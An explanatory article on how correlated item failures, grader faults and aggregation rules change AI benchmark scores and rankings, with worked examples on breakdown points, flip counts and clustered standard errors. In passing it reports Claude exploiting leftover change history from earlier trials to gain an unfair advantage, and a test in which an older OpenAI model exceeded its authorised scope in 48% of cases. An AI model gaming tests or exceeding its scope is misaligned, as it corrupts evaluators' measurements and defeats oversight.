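# How few correlated item failures can change a headline AI safety or capability score

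## From graded items to a headline score

In an AI evaluation, a developer, a government institute or an outside company tests an AI model by giving it questions or tasks, grading the results, and reducing the grades to one number or one place in a ranking. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, so that different models take the same test. Some benchmarks measure capability, such as skill at repairing software, while others measure safety, such as how often a model complies with a harmful request. Most readers see only the headline score, in a company's announcement or on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models.

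A headline score combines anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of graded results, some of which may be wrong. The number of results that would have to change to alter the score, or the order of the models, depends partly on the rule that combines the grades. It also depends on whether results go wrong one at a time or in groups, because a single cause can make a whole group wrong.

### One item's path to the leaderboard

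An evaluation consists of items, each a single question, coding task or harmful request. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "test item" for an item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, uses "task", and "trial" for each attempt at a task.

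Each item in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, is a report of a problem in a popular Python project on GitHub. A program called the evaluation harness gives the model the report and access to the project's code, and the model responds with a set of changes to that code. A grader, the logic that decides how good a response is, then runs the project's tests. The response passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that worked before. The item score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An aggregate, here the percentage of passes, combines the item scores, and the leaderboard sorts the models by it.

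Multiple-choice questions usually need only a parser, a short program that extracts the chosen letter from the response and compares it with the answer key. A program like this can't assess whether a business report is good or whether a reply to a question about poisons is dangerous, so evaluators often give those responses to a judge, a second language model or a classifier that grades according to written instructions. Human graders are slow and expensive, but careful evaluators still use their grades as the standard for checking a judge.

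Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, divide the calculation of a benchmark score into three operations: selecting the items, scoring each one, and aggregating the scores. Ordinary accuracy is the simplest case. The evaluator uses every item, scores each 0 or 1, and takes the mean. A grading error enters at the second operation and becomes part of a percentage at the third, after which nobody can find it without going back to the individual items.

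### How item scores become one number

The mean is the most common aggregate. Evaluators often report only the proportion of correct outputs, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of work at the US standards agency. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or wholly on the share of responses in one of two categories, such as harmful and harmless.

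A model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often allow several attempts. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the average probability that all k succeed. If a model has a 75% chance on each independent attempt at an item, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for products that customers expect to work every time.

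Rank-based aggregates start from comparisons between models. An evaluator can average a model's rank across several tests, or count how often its response beats a rival's. GDPval-AA, a test of office work, used the second method. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how two models answered the same prompt, a third model (Gemini 3 Pro) judged the result a win, a loss or a tie, and the testers converted the outcomes into Elo ratings. GPT-5.2 led with 1428, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399. These ratings can't be directly converted into a number of items solved.

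Some headline scores average several benchmarks into a composite. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) builds version 5 of its Intelligence Index from nine benchmarks, with weights between 5% and 15%. Two of them each carry 10% of the index, but one has 40 hard physics questions and the other has 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions. If both are scored as plain percentages of correct answers, each physics question is worth a quarter of a point on the index, and each question in the larger set is worth a hundredth of a point. The choice of benchmarks can also change rankings. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that removing one of six benchmarks from a composite dropped the leading model to fourth place.

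### Narrow gaps at the top

A quarter of a point can matter because models' scores are often close. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis had two models tied for the lead at 53, with the next at 51. Version 5 of the index, in October, put the leaders at 58 and 57. By mid-November the lead had grown to about three points, with Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* giving that model 65. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) still reported a one-point gap, equal to four physics questions, between Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). The leaders were also close on the research institute Epoch AI's index, which uses a different scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166, 164 and 162 for the top three.

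Two models may get different results on only a few items. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a system for building tests of AI agents, compared five pairs of stronger and weaker agents on 52 new tasks. In two of the pairs, the pass rates differed by 0.019, or one task in 52. The agents in one of these pairs got different results on three tasks, and those in the other on seven. The items that decide a ranking may also be unreliable. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) held the items and models fixed and varied only the test configuration. It traced the order of neighbouring models on leaderboards to items whose results change with the configuration.

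People use headline scores to make decisions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* expects evaluation reports to inform decisions about buying and deploying AI. OpenAI has said that benchmark results inform its safety decisions, and it also uses them to describe its models to the public. Its release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model OpenAI's most aligned and cites a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. It matters whether grading errors are scattered or shared, because a few scattered mistakes could hardly produce a difference that large unless the test was very small, but a single fault in a grader that scored every case could, in principle.

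### Items that fail together

Failures are correlated when failing one item makes a model more likely to fail certain others than its overall failure rate would suggest. A group of items that tend to succeed or fail together is a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives two examples, which are questions about the same passage in a reading test and versions of the same question in different languages in a multilingual test. Clusters can also be looser. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) counts the mathematical questions in a test as one cluster. A "common cause" is a single fault or property that changes the results of many items at once.

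A shared prompt template can cause many items to fail together. Yu and colleagues note that many tests for social bias use demographic templates, which keep the wording the same and change only the group. If the fixed wording leads a model to decline because it resembles a request to stereotype, the model will probably decline for nearly every group, and the same phrasing will account for dozens of refusals in the results.

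A single flaw in a grader can also cause many items to be scored wrongly. Suppose a parser looks for a letter after the word "Answer", but a new model puts its letter in a box at the end. The parser will mark many correct answers wrong. Similarly, a judge that mistakes detailed refusals for compliance would make a model look less safe than it is.

Coding benchmarks often take several items from one code repository, which holds the files for a software project. If the project depends on a package that can no longer be downloaded, its tests may crash on all of those items, no matter what the model wrote.

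Leaked answers raise scores. If someone posts the solutions to a batch of questions online and they end up in a model's training data, the model may get the whole batch right by recalling the answers. Leaks can also happen during the test. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the code change history left from earlier trials. The company's guide recommends a clean environment for every trial, partly because leftover files or a shortage of memory can cause several trials to fail for the same reason.

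More varied items offer some protection. NAAIMES advises evaluators that diversity reduces the risk of "shared idiosyncrasies" affecting the results. A 500-item benchmark drawn from five sources is more exposed to a problem with one source than a 500-item benchmark drawn from 100.

### When the model fails and when the measurement fails

A model may score zero on ten items because it can't do what they require, perhaps because they all involve a software library that it handles badly. It may also have done the work properly and lost the marks because the test environment was broken. The item scores and the aggregate are identical in both cases.

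Real weaknesses come in groups. When NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, it found that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for them. This suggests that the models were weaker at the kind of chemistry tested, although unusual difficulty can also be a sign of faulty questions.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists four common ways that measurement can fail: the answer key is wrong, the grading procedure is wrong or inconsistent, the question has more than one defensible answer, or the item depends on a skill the test was not meant to measure. Anthropic reports a case that combined some of these. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions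 were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model acts as an agent), so the grading faults do not account for the whole increase.

A measurement failure can change scores without changing ranks. In *Benchmark Factory*, a grader from a different model family scored the agents about 11.5 points higher but ranked them in the same order. A fault threatens the ranking when it affects models unequally. According to Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR found such a fault in some of its own tasks. The instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required models to exceed it, which penalised models that followed the instructions relative to those that ignored them.

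The aggregate score doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, so someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails an item on all of many attempts, the item is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable. In one borderline case, Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the task was supposed to measure.

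Broken items need repair or removal, but removing items that a model genuinely failed would inflate its score. Genuine failures still need careful interpretation when they share a cause. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Ten genuine failures on one template all count against benchmark accuracy, but they may provide little more evidence about generalized accuracy than a single failure would, since a change of wording might eliminate all ten.

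### The worked example

The calculations below use an invented evaluation with 500 items in 50 clusters of ten, such as ten coding tasks from each of 50 repositories. Every item counts equally and scores 0 or 1. Model A solves 400 items and model B solves 395, so A ranks first with 80.0% to B's 79.0%. Each item is worth 0.2 percentage points and each cluster is worth 2. The gap between the models is five items, or half a cluster.

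With these totals, a leaderboard would show 80.0 for A and 79.0 for B regardless of how the failures are distributed across clusters or how much the two models' failures overlap. A's 100 failures might be spread evenly, two in each cluster, or A might fail every item in ten clusters and none in the other 40. B might fail every item that A fails plus five more, so that the two differ on only five items, or they might have no failures in common and differ on 205.

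## The breakdown point, and what it means for an average

In the worked example, model A leads model B by five items out of 500. The safety of that lead depends partly on how likely five results are to be wrong, and partly on how far five wrong results can move the aggregate, which is a matter of arithmetic. Statisticians measure the second factor with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate useless. They developed it for measurements with no upper limit, such as distances or incomes, where one misplaced decimal point can ruin an average. Item scores stay between 0 and 1, so the idea needs adapting.

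### The classical definition

An estimator is a rule for turning a sample of data into an estimate. The mean and the median are both estimators. In *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, Hampel (1971) defined the breakdown point for a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size. That definition is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the sample grows without limit. Evaluations have a fixed number of items, so the version that suits them comes from a 1983 paper by David Donoho and Peter Huber. In *Least Median of Squares Regression*, Rousseeuw (1984) chose their version because it works for finite samples.

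Imagine an adversary who may replace some of the data with any values at all and who wants to do as much damage as possible. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a formula for the breakdown point of an estimator T at a sample x of n values. Slightly simplified, it is

ε*(T, x) = (1/n) × min { k : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ }

Here x′ is any sample the adversary can make by replacing up to k values, and "sup" is the upper limit of the resulting change in the estimate. The breakdown point is the smallest number of replacements that lets the adversary push the estimate as far as they like, divided by the sample size.

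A single bad value can make the mean arbitrarily large. The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4. Replacing the 6 with 6,000 raises the mean to about 1,203, and a larger replacement raises it further. In general, replacing one value x with a value v changes the mean by (v − x)/n, which has no limit as v grows. The breakdown point of the mean is therefore 1/n, which is 20% for five values and 0.2% for 500.

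The median of the same five numbers is also 4, and it stays 4 if the 6 becomes 6,000, or even if both the 5 and the 6 do, because the middle value is still the original 4. Changing a third number to 6,000 would make the median 6,000, so the breakdown point is 3/5. For n values, Davies and Gather give the median's breakdown point as (n + 1)/2, rounded down to a whole number and divided by n. For 500 values this is 250/500, or half.

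If adding a constant to every value always adds the same constant to the estimate, as it does for the mean and the median, the estimator's breakdown point cannot exceed about half. An adversary who controls half the sample can replace that half with copies of the original values shifted up by a million. The data then consist of two equally large groups a million apart, and either could be the genuine one. The estimator gives the same result whichever group is genuine, so it cannot stay near the genuine group in both cases.

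The trimmed mean is a compromise that drops the g smallest and g largest of n values and averages the rest. If g values are bad, any that lie outside the range of the good ones are dropped, so the average stays within that range. If g + 1 values are bad and all are huge, one survives the trimming and can move the average arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is therefore (g + 1)/n. Trimming 10% from each end of a 500-value sample drops 50 values per side, so it takes 51 bad values, or 10.2%, to break the result. When g is zero, the trimmed mean is the ordinary mean, with a breakdown point of 1/n.

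Sources define the breakdown point slightly differently. Donoho and Huber count the smallest number of bad values that can ruin an estimator, while *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, counts the largest number that an estimator can tolerate. The notes therefore give the mean a breakdown point of 0 instead of 1/n. This difference of one item is not important.

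A breakdown point can depend on the data as well as the estimator. Davies and Gather show this with the median absolute deviation, which measures spread as the median distance of the values from their median. When 11 values are all different, the adversary must replace five to break it. But Davies and Gather construct a sample of 11 in which five values equal 1.3. Changing one of the others to 1.3 makes six of the 11 distances zero, so the measured spread is also zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread. The ties lower the breakdown point from 5/11 to 1/11. Results on graded items are nearly all tied, since each is either 0 or 1.

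### Why a percentage never breaks down

Regrading m items out of n can move a model's accuracy by at most m/n, so regrading six items in 500 can move it by at most 1.2 percentage points. Even an adversary who controlled all 500 could only push the score to 0% or 100%, so the infinite change in the classical definition never occurs. The MIT notes point out that a statistic whose values all lie in a compact set (for numbers, a closed and bounded range such as 0 to 1) "trivially" has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible. By this measure a benchmark score is perfectly robust, as is a leaderboard that gives every model 50%.

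One way around the problem is to use the general definition in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points*. An estimate breaks down, under this definition, when bad data can bring it arbitrarily close to the edge of its possible range, which here is 0% or 100%. Model A, with 400 passes out of 500, would reach 100% if a faulty grader turned its 100 failures into passes, so its breakdown point is 100/500, or 20%. A model that scores 99% would have a breakdown point of 1%.

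This is sensible for some purposes, and it is relevant to safety scores, many of which are close to zero. But for a plain percentage, it is just the distance from the score to the nearer end of the scale, which anyone can see from the leaderboard. It also doesn't help compare models. Model B has 105 failures, so its breakdown point is 21%, slightly higher than A's, but this doesn't tell us whether B belongs in second place.

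Leaderboard readers usually worry more that the wrong model is in first place than that a grading fault will send a model to exactly 100%. A small change in scores can make a ranking wrong, so for rankings it makes more sense to measure how much bad data would reverse the conclusion. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) wrote that "different needs require different definitions" and that the breakdown point should be a flexible tool, fitted to the problem.

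### Counting the items that reverse a ranking

The flip count is the smallest number of items whose removal or regrading reverses a stated conclusion, such as "A ranks above B". (This is not a standard term.) Dividing the flip count by the total number of items gives a fraction comparable to a breakdown point.

To work it out for two models, we sort the items by who solved them. Items that both models solved or both failed add the same amount to each total, so they don't affect A's lead. If a is the number of items that only A solved and b is the number that only B solved, A's lead, L, is a − b. In the worked example, L is 5, whether a is 6 and b is 1, or a is 105 and b is 100.

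Suppose first that reviewers find some items defective and delete them. Deleting an item that only A solved hurts A most, because it reduces A's lead by one. Five such deletions leave the models tied at 395 out of 495. A sixth leaves A with 394 out of 494 and B with 395, so B ranks first by 80.0% to 79.8%. The flip count is therefore 6, or 1.2% of the benchmark.

The one exception is when B failed every item that A failed plus five more, which makes b zero. Deleting the five items that only A solved then produces a tie, but no deletion can put B ahead, because B solved no item that A failed. This is true even though A's lead is only one percentage point.

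Regrading changes results but leaves the items in place. It can affect one model alone, for example when a parser can't read that model's answer format. A's lead shrinks by one for each of B's failures regraded as a pass and each of A's passes regraded as a failure. Again, five corrections give a tie and six reverse the order. This holds even when b is zero, since B can gain passes on items that both models were thought to have failed.

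Some corrections change both models' results on the same item. Suppose the answer key to a multiple-choice question lists C, but the right answer is D. A chose C and B chose D. Correcting the key takes a pass from A and gives one to B, which cuts A's lead by two. Three such corrections turn a lead of five into a deficit of one, so the flip count is 3, or 0.6% of the items. If both models had chosen C, the same error would have raised both scores without changing their order.

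| Change to an item | Effect on A's lead | Number needed to reverse the order | With a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an item that only A solved | −1 | L + 1, possible only if b is at least 1 | 6 |
| Regrade one model's result, in B's favour | −1 | L + 1 | 6 |
| Swap the two models' results on an item that only A solved | −2 | L/2 rounded down, plus 1 | 3 |

Anyone quoting a flip count therefore needs to say what kind of change it counts and whether a tie is enough. The classical literature makes a similar distinction. Donoho and Huber's definition is based on replacing data, which is closest to regrading. *Breakdown Points for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* describes an "addition breakdown point", the smallest proportion of new points that an adversary must add to move an estimate as far as possible. The benchmark equivalent would be adding items that only B can solve, and six of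 those would also put B ahead.

The flip count describes a worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the items that matter. Errors scattered at random rarely do. Suppose six of the 500 items are deleted at random. If a is 105 and b is 100, the chance that all six are items that only A solved is about 1 in 13,000. If a is 6 and b is 1, the chance is about 1 in 21 trillion. The flip count is 6 in both cases. A low flip count thus means that a small number of errors could make the ranking wrong, not that it probably is wrong. How worrying that is depends on whether those items are likely to be affected together, as they can be by a shared fault.

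### Averages of category averages

Every item in the worked example has the same weight, but many benchmarks use a macro-average, which is the mean of the scores for each category of items. This prevents a category with many items from dominating the result, but it gives more weight to each item in a small category. With C categories, an item in a category of n_c items has a weight of 1/(C × n_c), compared with 1/n in a plain mean of all n items.

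Suppose the 500 items fall into five categories of 240, 120, 80, 40 and 20 items, and each category counts for a fifth of the headline score. An item in the smallest category is then worth 1/(5 × 20), or one percentage point, which is five times its value in the plain mean. An item in the largest is worth about 0.083 points. It would take 12 regraded results in the largest category to move the score as much as one in the smallest.

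The effect on the flip count depends on which categories A's lead comes from. If A solved four more items than B in the largest category and one more in the smallest, and the two are level elsewhere, A leads by about 1.33 points. Regrading two of one model's results in the smallest category takes two points off A's lead and reverses the order, whereas the plain mean required six regraded results. An answer-key error that swaps both models' results on a single item in that category would also reverse the order. If A's five extra passes all come from the largest category, the lead is only 0.42 points, and one regraded result in the smallest category reverses it.

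Deleting items is a little more complicated with a macro-average, because removing an item shrinks its category and raises the weight of the items left in that category. A careful analyst would recompute the category scores after each deletion instead of giving every item a fixed weight.

A macro-average can still be reasonable, because the smallest category may cover something important enough to justify a fifth of the score, such as requests about biological weapons. But the total number of items is then a poor guide to how stable the score is, and a benchmark of several thousand items can have a flip count of one or two.

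### Ten leaderboards with tasks removed

Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied a version of the breakdown point to real leaderboards. Researchers routinely call the model with the best average "state of the art". Oh argues that a better average only establishes that a model ranks first on average, but readers may also expect the improvement to be large, the model to win on most tasks, and the ranking to survive small changes to the benchmark. Oh uses the breakdown point to test the last of these.

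For a benchmark with k parts and two models, A and B, of which A has the lower average error, Oh's formula is

BP(A, B) = (1/k) × min { |S| : A's average error without S ≥ B's average error without S }

S is a set of parts that the analyst removes, and |S| is the number of parts in it. The formula gives the smallest share of the benchmark whose removal erases A's lead. The "≥" sign means that a tie counts as losing the lead. In the 500-item example, Oh's measure would be 5/500, or one item fewer than the flip count for a strict reversal.

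The measure is easy to compute. The analyst sorts the parts by A's advantage over B, then removes them one at a time, largest first, until A's lead is gone. This greedy procedure gives the exact minimum because A stays ahead as long as its remaining advantages add up to more than zero, and removing the largest ones reduces that sum fastest.

The parts in Oh's analysis are the subjects, datasets or dimensions that each leaderboard averages, rather than single items, and each part may contain hundreds of items. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or among all 14 usable models on a forecasting benchmark, for a total of 1,702 pairs. Oh counted a ranking as fragile on this test if its breakdown point was 0.2 or less, meaning that removing a fifth of the parts or fewer could end the lead.

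| Leaderboard | What it tests | Parts | Removals that still count as fragile | Share of pairs that are fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models, on exam subjects | 57 | up to 11 | 35% |
| LiveBench | Language models, on regularly replaced questions | 21 | up to 4 | 36% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 1 | 32% |
| Open VLM | Models that handle images and text | 29 | up to 5 | 41% |
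| VBench | Video generation | 16 | up to 3 | 47% |
| TabArena, two classes | Prediction from tables of data | 30 | up to 6 | 59% |
| TabArena, several classes | Prediction from tables of data | 8 | 1 | 52% |
| TabArena, regression | Prediction from tables of data | 13 | up to 2 | 55% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | up to 14 | 57% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | up to 14 | 75% |

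Pooling the ten leaderboards gives 797 fragile pairs, or 47%. But some of the leaderboards are closely related. Three come from TabArena, and two use the same forecasting models and data but measure error differently. Oh counted each forecast horizon (how far ahead a model predicts) separately, so the 72 parts of the forecasting benchmark come from only 18 datasets, and results for the same dataset probably rise and fall together. The two leaderboards for pure language models are among the more stable, though about a third of their rankings still fail the test.

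The classical problem returns in the forecasting result because squared error has no upper limit. Squaring also makes a large error on one dataset much larger relative to the rest, so a single unusual dataset can dominate the average, as the 6,000 did above. Changing from absolute to squared error raised the share of fragile pairs from 57% to 75%.

Fragility is also more common near the top of the table, where most headline comparisons are made. Among the ten best models on HELM MMLU, 49% of pairs were fragile, compared with 19% among the best 60, where many pairs consist of a strong model and a much weaker one.

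### Why the size of the lead isn't enough

Oh says that fragility is not the same as a narrow lead, though those figures might suggest it is. An invented example supports this. Suppose a benchmark averages ten categories. Model A beats model B by one point in every category, so its average lead is one point. Removing categories can't put B ahead, because B doesn't do better in any of them. Model C beats B by 20 points in one category and loses by one point in each of the other nine. C's average lead is 1.1 points, slightly larger than A's, but removing a single category reverses it.

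The size of the lead is enough when every part has the same small maximum effect, as with single items in a plain mean, where A's advantage on an item can only be 1, 0 or −1. Oh's breakdown point is then (a − b)/n, which is the gap between the two scores, and a flip count mostly just converts that gap from percentage points to items. A flip count is more useful for macro-averages, composites and other scores whose parts can differ by large amounts, but calculating it for those scores requires the results for each part, not only the totals.

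If a company's work resembles the benchmark as a whole, C is the better choice on average, and its dependence on one category is no reason to avoid it. Oh accepts that averages help people find good models, and objects only to treating them as proof of general superiority. In Oh's example, someone who wants a chemistry tutor could choose the model with the best overall MMLU score and find it weak at chemistry. A low breakdown point doesn't show which situation a buyer is in because, as Oh acknowledges, it may reflect a diverse benchmark as easily as a lead that rests on a few tasks.

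### Whether 20% is the right threshold

Oh presents 0.2 as a conventional threshold in robust statistics below which an estimator is fragile, citing Hampel's 1971 paper and a 1987 book by Peter Rousseeuw and Annick Leroy. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, instead treated breakdown points below 5% as low and those close to 50% as high, and thought that uncritical use of the low ones was "just as foolish" as uncritical insistence on the high ones. A lead that vanished when a tenth of the tasks were removed would be fragile by Oh's threshold but above Huber's 5% mark.

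More importantly, the two kinds of breakdown point measure different things. The classical one usually describes a procedure. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n whatever the data, so every mean of more than five values would fail a classical threshold of 0.2. Oh's version describes a particular result, so two pairs of models on the same leaderboard can have very different values even though the same mean produced both rankings. The scales also differ. Ordinary estimators of an average have a classical breakdown point of at most about 0.5, but a model that wins on every task keeps its lead until every task has been removed. A cutoff chosen for one scale therefore has no obvious meaning on the other.

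The threshold is unreasonably high when applied to single items. The breakdown point then equals the gap between the scores, so A would need a lead of more than 20 percentage points to pass. With A on 80%, B could score no more than 59.8%. Few neighbouring models on a leaderboard are that far apart, so almost every close ranking would fail, and the test couldn't separate doubtful rankings from sound ones. The threshold therefore can't be carried over to individual questions, though this isn't an error in Oh's study, which used larger parts.

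The removal test also depends on the number of parts. On a leaderboard with eight datasets, a pair is fragile only if removing a single dataset ends the lead, since removing two would exceed the one-fifth limit. When Oh sampled just seven of the 57 MMLU subjects, 14% of pairs were fragile on this test, compared with 35% when all 57 were used. The lower figure is more likely due to the same one-removal limit than to smaller exams giving more stable rankings.

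A rough calculation lets us compare the threshold with an ordinary significance test. If the tasks are independent and A's advantages over B follow a bell curve, a breakdown point of 0.2 corresponds to an average advantage of about 0.35 standard deviations. With 57 tasks, that is about 2.6 times the standard error (the typical error from the chance selection of tasks), which most researchers would accept as a real difference. With eight tasks, it is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. So a ranking at Oh's threshold may be quite well supported on a large benchmark but hardly supported at all on a small one.

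The mismatch grows with the number of tasks. With 1,000 independent tasks, a lead that barely reached the usual 5% significance level would disappear after removing the 26 tasks most favourable to A, or 2.6% of the total. Nobody would remove those 26 by accident, and the lead may be genuine. Oh says that the thresholds are for measurement, not standards for publication, and that other values could be defended. On that reading, 47% is the share of rankings that depend on a fifth of the benchmark or less, and it doesn't mean that nearly half of the rankings are wrong.

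## What changes when items fail together

The comparison with significance tests above assumed independent items, but items in the same cluster tend to fail together. This makes the headline score a less precise estimate of the model's ability, and it means a single fault can change enough results to reverse a ranking. A standard statistical correction accounts for the loss of precision, but it doesn't measure how many faults it would take to reverse a ranking.

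### How correlation shrinks a sample

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in item results that lies between clusters, which here are repositories. Model A in the worked example passes 80% of its items, so its results, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. ρ would be 0 if A had the same underlying pass rate in every repository, and 1 if it passed everything in some repositories and nothing in the rest. With ρ at 0.3, the variance between repositories is 0.3 × 0.16, or 0.048, so A's underlying pass rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across repositories.

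ρ is also the correlation between two items in the same cluster. With ρ at 0.3, an item that A fails raises the chance that A fails another item from that repository from 20% to 44%.

The variance of a mean is the sum of all the items' variances and covariances, divided by n². If each item has variance σ² and belongs to a cluster of m items, it has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others. This gives

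variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision. For A's 80% on 500 items in clusters of ten, the results are:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
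| 0 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 135 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 5.7 |

With ρ at 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for A's score runs from about 73% to 87%, instead of 76% to 84%. Adding 500 items from the same 50 repositories would raise the effective sample size only from 135 to 149, while adding 500 items from 50 new repositories would double it to 270.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are typically far too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. A 500-item benchmark may also have this problem if its effective sample size is only 135.

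### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance, and real clusters vary in size. In 2024 *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that avoids both problems. The formula is

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in the same cluster, and s̄ is the mean score. The sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. A pair adds to the sum if both items pass or both fail, and subtracts from it if only one passes. If results within clusters are uncorrelated, the sum is close to zero, leaving the ordinary standard error. If results within clusters are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

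*Adding Error Bars to Evals* measured both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The effective sample sizes below are calculated from the ratios between the two errors.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
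| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 questions | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

Like the worked example, MGSM has ten items per cluster, and its figures imply a ρ of about 0.28. The 0.3 used above is therefore realistic for at least one well-known benchmark.

To compare two models, the analyst applies the same method to the difference between their scores on each item, so failures that both models share cancel out. The relevant ρ is that of the differences, which can be much smaller than the ρ of either model's own results.

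Some careful analyses leave out clustering. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used millions of item-level results to derive a rule of thumb for comparing models. Under this rule, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, which would be 1.8 points for A and B. Wang omitted the clustered correction for simplicity but called it "potentially impactful". If the differences between two models cluster by repository, the rule will make their ranking look more certain than it is.

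### Counting faults instead of items

A clustered standard error describes how much A's lead might vary if evaluators drew a new set of repositories. To find how many faults in the existing repositories would reverse the lead, we can instead use a cluster flip count, which is the flip count with whole clusters removed or regraded rather than single items.

Suppose A solves eight of the ten items in one repository and B solves two. Reviewers find that the repository's tests are broken, so they remove all ten items. A now has 392 passes out of 490 and B has 393, so B ranks first. Reversing the order took six deletions of single items, but removing this one repository is enough. Oh's greedy procedure also finds the cluster flip count for deletions if the analyst applies it to clusters and continues until B is ahead.

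Two sets of results can have the same clustered standard error and very different cluster flip counts:

| | Lead from one repository | Lead from many repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories where A leads | 1, by six items | 21, by one item each |
| Repositories where B leads | 1, by one item | 16, by one item each |
| Repositories where they are level | 48 | 13 |
| A's total lead | 5 items | 5 items |
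| Clustered standard error of the lead | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Item deletions needed to reverse it | 6 | 6 |
| Cluster deletions needed to reverse it | 1 | 6 |

The clustered standard error gives some warning of this fragility. With 50 clusters of equal size, a lead that can be reversed by deleting one cluster is never much larger than one clustered standard error, so it would not pass a significance test. But the lead in the right-hand column would also fail the test, even though reversing it takes six faulty repositories.

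Regrading can reverse even a statistically significant lead, because it can change results on which the models currently agree. Suppose that A solves everything B solves, plus five more items in five different repositories. The one-point lead is then 2.4 times its clustered standard error of 0.42 points, which most researchers would call significant. If a grading fault wrongly gave A ten passes in one repository, correcting it would leave A with 390 passes to B's 395. However A's passes are distributed, regrading a single repository could reverse this ranking if the fault affected only A. A averages eight passes per repository, so at least one repository has eight or more, and losing them would put A behind.

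The cluster flip count still describes a worst case, but that case is much more likely to arise by chance. In the left-hand column of the table, a randomly chosen faulty repository has a 1 in 50 chance of being the one that flips the result, compared with at most 1 in 13,000 for six random item deletions. These figures don't measure how often repositories are faulty.

### Faults shared by every item

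If all the items share a common cause, the whole benchmark is one cluster. The design effect is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many items there are. With ρ at 0.01, 500 items have an effective sample size of 83, and 5,000 items have one of 98. At that ρ, the standard error for a model scoring 80% never falls below four percentage points.

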